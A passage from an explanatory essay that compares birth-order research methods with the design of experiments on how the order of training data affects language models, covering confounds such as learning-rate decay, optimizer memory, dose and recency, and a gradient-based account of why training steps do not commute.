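4. Shuffle the birth orders at random, rerun everything, and repeat this 500 times. Shuffled data contain no real effect, so they show how many significant results chance alone produces.

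The shuffling is necessary because the 720 analyses use overlapping data. If chance makes one significant, it will often make dozens of others significant too, so a researcher cannot simply expect 5% of them to be false positives. Rohrer and colleagues shuffled birth orders only among siblings in the within-family sample, and only among people from families of the same size in the between-family sample. This prevented impossible assignments, such as a fourth-born child in a two-child family.

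For positive reciprocity, the tendency to return favours, 10.4% of the analyses were significant. At least as many analyses were significant in 77 of the 500 shuffled datasets, which gives a p-value of 0.154. The table shows this result and five others. A negative difference means that later-borns scored lower than firstborns.

| Trait | Median difference (standard deviations) | Significant analyses | Shuffled datasets with at least as many | p-value |
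|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported intellect | −0.130 | 63.6% | 0 of 500 | 0.002 or less |
| Interpersonal trust | −0.055 | 16.3% | 24 of 500 | 0.048 |
| Impulsivity | 0.043 | 13.1% | 41 of 500 | 0.082 |
| Positive reciprocity | 0.017 | 10.4% | 77 of 500 | 0.154 |
| Political orientation | 0.019 | 2.6% | 254 of 500 | 0.508 |
| Patience | −0.002 | 0.0% | 500 of 500 | 0.998 or more |

Only intellect showed a clear effect. Trust barely passed the usual threshold for significance, and ten independent tests of traits with no effect would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. Rohrer and colleagues also discounted the result for trust because none of the within-family analyses was significant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the within-family sample had only 925 to 1,245 people, depending on the trait. If 1,200 people formed 600 sibling pairs whose scores correlated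 at 0.2, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.15 standard deviations, nearly three times the 0.055 it found for trust. The absence of an effect on trust in two-child families, the largest group, is stronger evidence against the result.

To show how much freedom researchers have in choosing an analysis, Rohrer and colleagues picked two of their 720 analyses of positive reciprocity. In one, which compared siblings, adjusted for age and allowed any age gap, firstborns were significantly *more* likely to return favours. In the other, which compared people from different families and left out siblings born very close together or very far apart, firstborns were significantly *less* likely to do so. Rohrer and colleagues then offered a plausible theory for each result. Firstborns might return favours more because they absorb their parents' rules about fairness, or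 less because later-borns need cooperation to hold their own against a stronger sibling. A researcher could have presented either result as confirming a prediction.

A specification curve cannot correct a flaw that the analyses share, and it gives poor analyses as much weight as good ones. Half of the within-family analyses here used scores that were not adjusted for age, although a firstborn is always older than the siblings they are compared with. Shuffling would not reveal this problem because it breaks the link with age as well as the link with birth order, so an effect of age alone could still look significant against the shuffled data.

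The traits were also self-reported. Sulloway has argued that firstborns describe themselves in a more socially acceptable way, which could hide real differences. Ratings by people outside the family would help settle this, but few exist. A 1998 study found a few differences in the directions Sulloway predicted when peers rated the participants, but none when the participants rated themselves or their spouses rated them.

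Another possibility is that the effects are real but confined to the family. *Birth-order effects on risk taking are limited to the family environment* (Lejarraga, 2023) reached that conclusion for risk taking, using specification curves on 49,621 observations across a wide range of ages in Germany and the United States. This matches Harris's theory and could explain why siblings describe one another so differently even though surveys of adults find almost no birth-order effects.

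### A test in Indonesia

Nearly all of this evidence comes from rich Western countries, while the theories are about families in general. According to resource dilution theory, for example, each new child reduces the time and money available per child, so birth order should matter more where families are larger and poorer. Botzet, Rohrer and Arslan tested this in *Analysing effects of birth order on intelligence, educational attainment, big five*, using data on up to 11,188 people from a long-running survey in Indonesia. Birth order is especially visible in parts of the country, such as Bali, where firstborns are traditionally named Wayan and second-borns Made.

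Botzet and colleagues found no significant effect on intelligence, any of five broad personality traits or willingness to take risks. Their estimates for intelligence were precise enough to exclude the decline of 0.14 standard deviations (about 2 IQ points) per birth position that they calculated from siblings in the earlier Western data. Second-borns had slightly less schooling than firstborns and fifth-borns had more, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers used statistical estimates to fill in missing data.

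These results partly reflect differences between families, because Botzet and colleagues treated family baselines as random draws from a common distribution. The personality analyses included 5,805 people from 3,687 families, so at least 1,569 families contributed only one person, who could not be compared with a sibling. The analysis controlled for family size, but other differences between families could still have affected the estimates.

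The survey also asked only three questions about each personality trait, and people's answers were not very consistent. Cronbach's alpha, the standard index of consistency, ranged from 0.33 to 0.46, where 0.7 is a common minimum. If conscientiousness had a reliability of 0.39, as its alpha suggests, a true difference of 0.10 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.06 in the measured scores. However, alpha tends to underestimate the reliability of such short scales, and the Western surveys used similar ones. The intelligence test had a higher alpha, 0.61, so the lack of an effect on intelligence is harder to dismiss. The effect of a universal family process should have appeared in Indonesia too, so the small Western effect may depend on local customs, such as what parents expect of an eldest child.

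### The effect on intelligence

Studies in Western countries have repeatedly found the effect on intelligence, in different kinds of data. According to Scientific American's *How Birth Order Affects Your Personality*, the Norwegian epidemiologists Petter Kristensen and Tor Bjerkedal studied about 250,000 conscripts in 2007 and found that men with more older siblings had slightly lower IQs, after careful control for family size. *A within-family analysis of birth order and intelligence using population conscription data* compared Swedish brothers born between 1965 and 1977 and found that later-born brothers scored lower in families of every size from two to six children.

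At least one large study had a contrary result. Kanazawa (2012), in *Intelligence, birth order, and family size*, analysed a British study of 17,419 people and found that the apparent effect vanished once he controlled for the number of siblings. The sample was large enough to detect a decline of the size seen in other Western data, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. But the study compared people from different families, so the sibling comparisons in Sweden and in the three national surveys are better evidence on this question.

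Kristensen and Bjerkedal also looked for the cause. A second-born differs from a firstborn biologically, because the mother has already been through a pregnancy, and socially, because there is an older child in the house. These differences nearly always occur together, except when the elder sibling dies and the second-born grows up as the eldest. Men who grew up this way should score like other second-borns if the earlier pregnancy is responsible, and like firstborns if their place in the household is.

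According to Scientific American's *Intelligence Fostered by Firstborn Treatment*, second-borns who grew up as the eldest had an average IQ of 103. Third-borns averaged 100.3, but those who became the eldest after losing two elder brothers averaged 103.5. The scores followed social rank, which is strong evidence against a purely biological explanation.

This was a natural experiment without random assignment. Families that lose a child differ from those that do not, and grieving parents may give the next child unusual attention. But if child deaths were more common in poorer families, that would tend to lower these men's scores, so it could not explain why they did so well. Adoption provides a separate check, since adopted children's birth order in their new family is unrelated to their adoptive mother's pregnancies. Botzet and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which later-borns had less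 education even in families where all the children were adopted.

Neither result shows why being the eldest helps. Kristensen favours resource dilution, the theory that the eldest benefits from having the parents to themselves for a while. In the psychologist Robert Zajonc's confluence model, firstborns benefit from a more stimulating environment because they spend their early years mostly among adults. A child who becomes the eldest early in life would benefit under either theory.

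### Age, parents' decisions and influence between siblings

Comparing siblings still confuses the effects of birth order with those of age, because the firstborn is always the oldest when a family takes a personality test on the same day. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Birth Order Has Little Effect on Narrow Personality Traits*, Julia Rohrer explains that she might be more conscientious than her younger sister simply because people become more conscientious as they enter adulthood. Parents' ratings add another distortion. New parents may take a baby's crying as a sign of an anxious child, but by the second baby they know that all infants cry.

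Researchers can partly address this by estimating the typical score at each age and analysing how far each person scores above or below it, as Rohrer and colleagues did. Conscription tests are better, because brothers take them at about the same age. But brothers take them in different years, and average scores can change over time. Parents are also always older when a later child is born, so no sibling comparison can completely separate birth order from parental age.

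Comparing siblings also does not remove the bias from couples who stop after a difficult baby. Suppose that half of all babies are difficult, whatever their birth order, and that couples stop after one child if the first is difficult but have exactly two if the first is easy. Out of 100 couples, 50 stop at one child. The other 50 all have an easy firstborn, and 25 of them then have a difficult second child. A sibling comparison, which includes only these 50 couples' children, would find that no firstborns are difficult and half of second-borns are, a difference of 50 percentage points even though birth order has no effect. Family baselines cannot correct this bias, because it comes from which families have a second child.

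Westvik-Johari, Håberg and colleagues (2023) show how serious this can be in real data in *The challenges of selective fertility and carryover effects in within-sibship analyses*. They studied 5.7 million Nordic pregnancies to see whether fertility treatment such as IVF affects the risk that a baby is stillborn or dies within four weeks. Across the whole population, the odds of death were 1.21 times as high after treatment as after natural conception. When they compared siblings, the odds were only 0.36 times as high, which would imply that treatment prevented most deaths.

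The explanation is that the sibling comparison could use only mothers who had conceived at least one child naturally and at least one with treatment. Women who lost a first baby were more likely to have another (selective fertility) and more likely to use treatment to conceive it. The comparison therefore included unusually many families in which a naturally conceived baby had died and a baby conceived with treatment had lived. Among naturally conceived babies, 1.29% died in the sibling comparison, compared with 0.52% in the population. Among babies conceived with treatment, the rates were almost the same, at 0.72% and 0.68%.

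To reduce the bias, Westvik-Johari and colleagues compared second pregnancies among women whose first pregnancies had gone the same way. In this comparison, treatment had no consistent association with death. However, this method no longer compares siblings, because the babies have different mothers, and it needs very large samples.

The link between the first baby's death and the use of treatment for the second is an example of carryover, in which one sibling's exposure or outcome affects another's. Carryover can also happen when a firstborn helps a younger sibling with homework. If an advantage raises the firstborn's score by 3 points, and this help raises the younger sibling's score by 1 point, a researcher comparing the two would find a 2-point difference and underestimate the advantage by a third.

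*Evaluating indirect genetic effects of siblings using singletons* found signs in a large British health database that siblings influence each other's education. The researchers used polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic differences, to predict how long people stay in education. The scores predicted this better in people with older siblings than in firstborns, and about as well in firstborns as in only children. We would expect this pattern if older siblings influence younger ones more than the reverse, because siblings share many genes and a younger sibling's score therefore also carries information about the older one.

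Whether carryover between siblings counts as bias depends on the research question. Most theories of birth order concern how siblings affect one another, so removing that influence would remove part of the effect they describe. But a researcher who wants to know how parental attention affects a single child has to separate that effect from the influence of siblings.

### Measurement error in sibling differences

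Subtracting one sibling's score from another's removes what they have in common but keeps the errors in both measurements. Let r be the reliability of a test, which is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, and let c be the correlation between siblings' scores. If scores have a variance of 1, the difference between two siblings has a variance of 2(1 − c). Measurement error contributes 2(1 − r) of that, which leaves 2(r − c) for real differences. The reliability of the difference is therefore

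(r − c) / (1 − c)

With r = 0.8 and c = 0.6, this is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The test is fairly good at distinguishing unrelated people, but half of the variation in the differences between siblings is noise. If r is also 0.6, the reliability falls to zero, because the siblings have no real differences to measure.

This noise does not bias the average difference between firstborns and later-borns, but it does make it harder to detect. With r = 0.8 and c = 0.6, a perfect test would cut the variance of sibling differences from 0.8 to 0.4, so a study would need only half as many pairs. For pairs of unrelated people, the same test would cut the variance from 2 to 1.6, so a study would need only a fifth fewer pairs. Measurement error therefore reduces precision proportionally more in sibling comparisons, although they are still more precise than comparisons of the same number of unrelated pairs.

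Measurement error does more damage when it is in the supposed cause. Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, simulated families in which an exposure affected an outcome and family background did not confound the link. When the reliability of the exposure measure and the correlation between siblings' exposures were both 0.6, the sibling comparison estimated an effect of zero. The standard check for confounding tests whether a family's average exposure predicts the outcome once each sibling's own exposure is in the model. With a reliability of 0.7, a sibling correlation of 0.4 and 2,000 pairs, this check gave a statistically significant but false sign of confounding in about 90% of the simulated samples.

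This problem mostly doesn't affect data on birth order, because families rarely make mistakes about which child came first. It is more likely to affect studies of why birth order matters. For example, adult siblings will give imprecise answers about how much attention their parents gave each of them, so comparing siblings could make a real effect of attention look like an effect of family background.

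## What a fair comparison of training orders must hold fixed

The cheapest way to look for effects of training order is to compare released models, but this means comparing models from different families.

### Comparing released models

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) criticises post-training studies that use whatever base models are available, often without controlling for model size or for the amount and mix of pretraining data. A developer's training choices can also depend on how the model turned out. If a company adds a late round of safety training because its model did badly in early tests, late safety training will be more common among models that already had problems. The same bias arises in comparisons of birth order when couples stop having children after a difficult baby, because difficult babies are then more common among last-borns.

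A researcher could adjust for the known differences with a regression, as birth-order researchers did for family size. But a simple regression assumes that each difference has the same effect regardless of the others, which is often false for language models. Qi and colleagues trained more than 100 models from scratch, which let them vary one factor at a time. With 80 billion tokens of pretraining, models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters scored 14.1% and 13.2% on maths problems after fine-tuning. With 160 billion tokens, they scored 14.2% and 26.4%, so any fixed correction for size would be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

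### Following one training run

Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout a training run, so researchers can watch a single model develop. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for persona vectors in 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to a trait. The four traits were evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour.

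At each checkpoint, the model continued short texts about a character called Alex, whom the prompt described as having either the trait or its opposite. A second model judged which continuations were coherent and showed the intended character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues averaged the activations for each kind of continuation and subtracted one average from the other to get the persona vector. They tested the vector by adding it to a model's activations while the model was writing and measuring how much the trait score rose.

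The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may form even earlier, because the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. Vectors from early checkpoints still worked on the assistant after all of its post-training. The traits developed at different speeds, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of its pretraining had almost no effect on the final assistant.

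The early appearance of a trait direction does not show that early text has a special influence, though Moskvoretskii and colleagues cite it to argue that developers should intervene during pretraining, especially in its earliest stages. The later text presumably also contained plenty of villains and flatterers. If the first 13 billion tokens had contained no villains, the evil vector might have appeared a little later and ended up the same. Nobody trained a model that way, so the study has no other order to compare with the actual one.

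The earliest vectors also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Two random directions in so many dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so the early and final vectors share something, but much of the final direction formed later. A persona vector shows that a model can represent a trait, which is useful for predicting fiction, but not that the model tends to behave that way. Post-training weakened the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors mainly at the DPO stage, near the end of training, which fits at least as well with the view that recent material dominates.

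### How much runs differ by seed alone

To measure how much the seed alone changes the result of pretraining, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on standard tests was generally stable across seeds. Individual answers were much less so. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

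κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and κ between runs of the same size settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. They disagree on more than a third of the test although only the seed differs.

Measures of gender bias, which are closer to a disposition than accuracy is, varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable and that the models' actual biases differ less than their scores do. Either way, if a study trains only one model in each order, a difference between their scores on such a test would be weak evidence of an order effect.

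Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters went wrong, with sudden spikes in prediction error and unusually low final accuracy. If a fifth of runs failed like this, a study comparing two orders with one run each would have a 36% chance of including at least one failure. The true rate is uncertain, since none of the 40 smaller runs stood out in the same way.

Each seed in this collection changed both the model's initial parameters and the order of its documents, so the results do not show how much each change contributed to the variation. Branches of one checkpoint start with identical parameters and will probably differ less. But an order effect found in a single lineage may be specific to that lineage, so a study needs several lineages and several seeds within each.

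### When a growing training set looked like a benefit of order

Curriculum research has sometimes confused the effect of order with the effects of other changes that come with it. A common curriculum starts with only the easiest examples and gradually adds harder ones. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 images in four phases of 1,000 draws each, first from the easiest 250 images, then from the easiest 500, then 750, and finally all of them. Each of the easiest 250 images comes up 4 + 2 + 1.33 + 1 = 8.33 times on average, and each of the hardest 250 only once. In ordinary training with the same number of draws, each image would come up four times on average. If the curriculum works better, the reason could be the order, the extra repetition of some images or the small size of the early training set.

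*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2021) separated the effect of example order from the effect of a growing training set. It compared image classifiers trained easy-first, hard-first and in random order, with the training set growing in the same way in all three. On standard datasets, random order did as well as the other two or better, so the paper attributed any benefit entirely to the growing training set. But when training time was short or the data were noisy, easy-first training helped and hard-first training did not.

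In language models, Elgaar and Amiri avoided the growing set by using every text exactly once and changing only the order. The effects on grammar tests were mixed. Sorting texts by the variety of their verbs improved accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, though not in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on another type by about 14 points. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its accuracy advantage, so the direction of the sorting mattered as well as the sorting itself.

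But sorting by one property also changes others. The word-frequency order put more computer code near the start, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web text at the end, so its effects could come from the order of subjects. Elgaar and Amiri also trained extra seeds only for their two smallest models, which makes the results for the larger ones less certain.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues) trained more than 200 language models using six measures of difficulty and found that a curriculum can help as a warm-up. Other studies found only marginal gains. Part of the disagreement may come from a setting that many of these studies treated as a background detail.

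### Learning rate

The learning rate determines how far each batch of text moves a model's parameters. Developers usually lower it during training, which reduces the noise in the updates but also makes late text count for less. In simplified form, the update at step t is

new parameters = old parameters − η_t × g_t

where g_t is the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and η_t is the learning rate. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, describe η_t as an implicit weight on each piece of text. In their standard setting it fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, so the last texts had about one three-hundredth of the weight of those at the peak.

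One study trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from low to high quality. Sorting clearly beat shuffling when the learning rate stayed constant, but the advantage shrank as the learning rate decay became longer and deeper. A researcher who used only the standard decay schedule would have concluded that order hardly matters.

The learning rate schedule can reverse which order looks best. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs in which models already trained on general web text trained on more of it plus a fixed amount of mathematical text. Some runs saved all the mathematics for a final stage of only mathematics, while others introduced it earlier and mixed it with web text. Mixing gave the lower final error on mathematics when the learning rate decayed throughout this period,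 but saving the mathematics for the end was better when the rate was constant.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the tokens and the learning rate falls linearly from 1 to 0. The rate averages 0.05 over the last tenth of training, so a final stage of pure mathematics receives a total weight of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Spreading the same mathematics over the last fifth, as half of the mixture, gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, twice as much. With a constant rate of 1, both arrangements receive 0.1, and the pure final stage benefits from being more recent. These experiments measured prediction error on mathematics immediately after training, so they do not show how a disposition would respond or whether the differences would last.

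The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. It tested adding curated text to the last 10% of training. This gave the best score of all when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but when the rate had decayed along a cosine curve, the score was slightly lower than without the added text. The addition increased the amount of curated text, so dose varied here too.

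For a comparison of A-then-B with B-then-A, the simplest remedy is to keep the learning rate constant throughout both blocks and lower it only during the shared material C. If the rate falls during the blocks, whichever comes first gets more weight. With a constant rate, however, a test at t = 0 takes place before any decay, and Qi and colleagues warn that such checkpoints may perform below their potential. A researcher can copy each checkpoint, lower the copy's learning rate over a short stretch of text that is the same for every copy, and test the copy while the original continues training. Luo and colleagues found that averaging the last few checkpoints can replace much of the decay, although an average that included checkpoints from both blocks would blur the comparison.

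Every branch also needs the same learning-rate schedule before the blocks start. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping the rate constant in pretraining improved models after SFT. A difference in learning rate can therefore affect a later stage and be mistaken for an order effect.

### Optimizer state

The optimizer is the algorithm that converts gradients into parameter changes. The most common one, AdamW, keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, typically over ten to a thousand steps. When training switches from A to B, the first updates on B therefore partly reflect A. If one branch keeps these averages at the switch and another resets them, they differ in more than order.

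This carryover is probably minor in long runs. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested how well finished models predicted text from different points in their own training. Large changes to the length of the running averages had little effect on the pattern. Weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, mattered much more. With weight decay λ, the final parameters are a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update i has the weight

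c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × (1 − η_{i+2} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

Each later step multiplies an earlier update's weight by a number slightly below 1. If the learning rate is constant and 1/(ηλ) equals a fifth of the run, an update made 90% of the way through has 61% of the weight of the last one, and an update made halfway through has 8%.

The formula counts only the direct contribution of each update, so it cannot establish that recent material dominates, though it seems to support that view. Early text can also change the direction of later updates, and the formula cannot show whether it did. An early lesson could therefore have a lasting effect even after its own update had shrunk to almost nothing.

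### Dose, repetition, total training and competence

Changing when material is introduced often changes how much of it the model sees. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) began adding safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, so later starts meant less of it. Even when the number of tokens is the same, their share of training so far can differ. A billion-token block makes up half of all training so far if it ends at the 2-billion-token mark, but only 1% if it ends at 100 billion. Swapping the order of two blocks after a shared checkpoint avoids this problem, because once both are complete, the amount and share of each are the same in either order.

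Branches should use each text equally often, because repetition has its own effects. When Qi and colleagues increased the number of SFT passes through the same 100,000 maths examples, scores on similar problems rose until about eight passes, while scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked at two to four. Researchers should also check C for copies of A, since even a few would make the exposure to A recent again.

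The amount of training can also change whether order appears to matter. Elgaar and Amiri's small models looked similar across training orders after 10 to 60 billion tokens but had diverged by 300 billion. Comparing one order at 60 billion tokens with another at 300 billion would confuse the effect of order with the effect of training length.

The same text can teach a model different things depending on what the model already understands. Early in pretraining, a model mostly learns spelling and grammar from an essay on honesty. Qi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on maths problems helped more after more mathematical pretraining, and could even lower scores without it. Whether researchers should control for this depends on their question. A developer choosing when to add safety text wants to know the full effect of timing, including the effect of the model's poor comprehension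 at the start. A test of whether early material has a more lasting effect because it comes first should use models that already understand the material.

The table pairs each confound with its closest counterpart in birth-order research, though some of the matches are loose.

| Confound | Birth-order counterpart | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Richer parents, who can spend more on each child | Use equal amounts of each material in every branch |
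| Recency | Siblings' different ages on the day of the test | Train all branches on the same C and test repeatedly |
| Learning rate | Parents' greater age at later births | Keep it constant during A and B, then lower it during C |
| Optimizer state | Carryover from one child to the next | Keep it or reset it in every branch alike |
| Repeated passes | The extra weight of large families in some sibling models | Use every text once, or equally often |
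| Total training | Family size | Test all branches after the same number of tokens |
| Competence at exposure | A child's age when a sibling arrives | Start from a checkpoint that already understands A and B |

### Position, recency and total training

Position, recency and total training are linked by arithmetic, so they can't all vary independently. Bergsma and colleagues trained ten models on 50 billion tokens each and put the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. Dose and total training were the same for every model, but moving the text later in the run also moved it closer to the test, so position and recency changed together.

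Let p be the position of a short exposure, meaning how many tokens of training came before it, let T be the total training at the time of the test, and let r be the training since the exposure. Then

r = T − p

Suppose each has a straight-line effect on the score Y:

Y = a + b_p · p + b_T · T + b_r · r

Replacing r with T − p gives

Y = a + (b_p − b_r) · p + (b_T + b_r) · T

The data can determine only the two combinations in brackets, because adding any number to both b_p and b_r and subtracting it from b_T leaves every prediction the same.

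This can leave the main question open. Suppose a study finds that moving an exposure 100 billion tokens later, with total training fixed, raises the score by 2 points, and that adding 100 billion tokens of training, with the exposure's position fixed, lowers it by 3 points. One explanation is that later exposure works better (b_p = 2), models do not forget (b_r = 0) and training in general lowers the score (b_T = −3). Another is that earlier exposure works better (b_p = −1), models forget (b_r = −3) and training in general has no effect (b_T = 0). Both explanations fit the results exactly, and neither more runs nor random assignment would help to choose between them.

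Demographers have the same difficulty with age, period and cohort, because a person's age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth. The problem affects only straight-line trends, so researchers can still detect bends, such as forgetting that slows over time or a short window in which exposure has an unusually strong effect.

Long training on C also helps if forgetting slows over time. Suppose A and B are 1 billion tokens each. When training on C begins (t = 0), one branch has just finished A and the other finished it 1 billion tokens ago. After 100 billion tokens of C, the gaps are 100 billion and 101 billion. The 1-billion-token difference would matter as much as it did at the start if forgetting continued at a steady rate, but it hardly matters if forgetting slows down.

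### What neutral filler can separate

Swapping A and B moves both, so an order effect may come from the position of either. Replacing B with neutral filler (text with no apparent bearing on the behaviour) leaves only A to move. In the three hypothetical schedules below, N is 10 billion tokens of filler, and A is short enough that its length can be ignored. Positions, recency and totals are in billions of tokens. Each control replaces A with more filler.

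| Schedule | Position of A | Recency of A | Total training | Score | Control | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, N | 0 | 10 | 10 | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| N, A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| N, A, N | 10 | 10 | 20 | 52 | 46 | 6 |

The scores alone cannot isolate the effect of position, because adding filler to match one of position, recency, or total training always leaves the other two different. The first two schedules have equal total training but differ in position and recency, while the first and third have equal recency but differ in position and total training.

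Control models that never see A let a researcher separate the effect of training order from that of total training. Demographers have no equivalent control, because everyone has a birth year. Here the control scores fall from 50 to 46 as training continues, so total training accounts for 4 of the 6 points between the first and third schedules. The remaining 2 points favour early exposure. Comparing the second and third schedules in the same way shows that 10 billion tokens of filler reduced the effect of A by 10 points. A researcher who looked only at the first two schedules would have seen an 8-point advantage for late exposure, because the large amount of forgetting hid the small benefit of early exposure.

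Subtracting the control works only if total training changes the score by the same amount whether or not the model has trained on A. If more training makes a model express all its tendencies more strongly, the subtraction will not remove that effect. Filler also cannot separate the effect of A's position from the effect of the model's competence, because the model in the third schedule had already trained on 10 billion more tokens when it reached A. Starting every schedule from a well-trained checkpoint would narrow that gap in competence.

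The filler may also not be neutral. If A teaches honesty and the filler includes novels about successful liars, the filler may weaken the effect of A while barely changing the controls. Repeating the experiment with a different filler, such as chemistry textbooks, would show whether the apparent forgetting depends on which filler follows A.

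## Theory of when order leaves a lasting difference

The effect of a training stage depends on the parameters the previous stage left, as Acikgoz and colleagues observed in post-training. The effect of a single training step likewise depends on the parameters left by the step before it.

### Why two training steps need not commute

Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) derives how much the result of two small training steps changes when their order is swapped.

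Let θ₀ be the model's parameters at the start, and let the loss on A be the model's average prediction error on that material. The gradient g_A lists the slope of this loss for every parameter, and η is the learning rate. A step on A takes the model to

θ₀ − η g_A

The step on B starts from this new point, where the slopes of B's loss have changed slightly. The Hessian H_B is a matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each of B's slopes changes as each parameter moves. The parameters have just moved by −η g_A, so B's gradient is now about g_B − η H_B g_A. After both steps the model is at

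θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A

Swapping A and B gives the result for the other order. The terms in η are the same in both and cancel, which leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The product H_B g_A describes how a step on A changes B's gradient, and H_A g_B describes the reverse. If both losses are smooth, the error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to η³. If A and B depend on no parameters in common, a step on one leaves the other's gradient unchanged, so both products are zero and the order makes no difference.

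### A one-parameter example

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0. Stage A pulls it towards +1, with the loss (θ − 1)²/2, and stage B pulls it towards −1, with the loss (θ + 1)²/2. Both second derivatives equal 1, so a single step with a learning rate of 0.9 closes 90% of the distance to the target.

In the order A-then-B, the parameter first moves from 0 to 0.9. B's target is then 1.9 away, and B closes 90% of that distance, or 1.71, so the parameter ends at 0.9 − 1.71 = −0.81. By symmetry, B-then-A ends at +0.81. The formula gives the same gap: at the start g_A = −1 and g_B = +1, so the difference is 0.81 × (−1 − 1) = −1.62. If each stage closed only 10% of the distance, the two orders would end at −0.01 and +0.01, so making the learning rate 9 times smaller would make the gap 81 times smaller.

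Each branch ends near the target of its most recent stage. Whether the gap lasts depends on the shared third stage, C.

| Point in training | A then B | B then A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 0.9 | −0.9 | 1.8 |
| After the second stage | −0.81 | 0.81 | −1.62 |
| After a C that pulls towards 0 | −0.081 | 0.081 | −0.162 |
| After a C with no pull on this parameter | −0.81 | 0.81 | −1.62 |
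| After a C that pulls towards −1 or +1, whichever is nearer | −0.981 | 0.981 | −1.962 |

A third stage that pulls towards 0 shrinks the gap to a tenth of its size. An equally strong pull towards +5 would shrink it by the same amount, because the shrinkage depends on the pull's strength, not its target. A third stage with no pull on this parameter leaves the gap unchanged, however long the stage lasts. In the last row, C's loss has two low points, and the gap widens because the branches settle into different ones.

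Durability therefore depends on what later training changes. An effect on honesty might survive a billion tokens of mathematics but disappear after far fewer tokens of conversation, so a study that reports a durable effect has shown only that the effect survives the particular C it tested.

By the same reasoning, an effect can be latent. Suppose a model's test score is u × v, and the two orders have left u at −0.81 and +0.81 but v is still 0, so both branches score 0. If C then raises v to 1 without moving u, the scores become −0.81 and +0.81. Neural networks multiply the output of one layer by the parameters of the next, so something like this could happen in a real model.

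Real networks also have directions in which training barely moves the parameters. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) looked for parameter changes that leave a network's outputs on a given dataset almost unchanged. In one small network, the parameters could move about 300 times as far in these directions as in ordinary ones before the outputs changed noticeably. If training order left a difference in such a direction, further training on that dataset would hardly disturb it, although it could still affect how the network responds to other inputs. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that early exposure helps by building features that later training disturbs less.

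Weight decay would gradually close even these gaps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the gap by 0.9999, so 37% remains after 10,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens at half a million tokens per step. Fine-tuning often uses a learning rate nearer 0.00001, at which the same shrinkage would take a million steps. Such a gap could easily outlast post-training but not a long stretch of further pretraining.

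### How far the formula reaches

Sweeney tested the formula by using it to predict which order of two kinds of text would give a language model the lower loss on a third kind. In 1,020 trials with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the prediction was right 93% of the time after one training step on each kind, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 81.5% after 20 steps on each and 65.3% after 50. In most of the language-model experiments, training changed only 1–2% of the parameters, all in the last layer.

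A billion-token block takes about 2,000 steps at half a million tokens per step, far beyond the range of these tests. The formula explains why order can matter, but it cannot predict which order will be better after whole stages of training.

The formula also assumes an optimizer without memory. AdamW's running averages are a form of memory, and with AdamW the formula was right only 57.1% of the time after 20 steps. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that this memory makes the order effect proportional to η instead of η², which is much larger when η is small. With a common setting, the first gradient in a 16-step window has had about 81.5% of its full effect by the end of the window, while the last has had only 10%.

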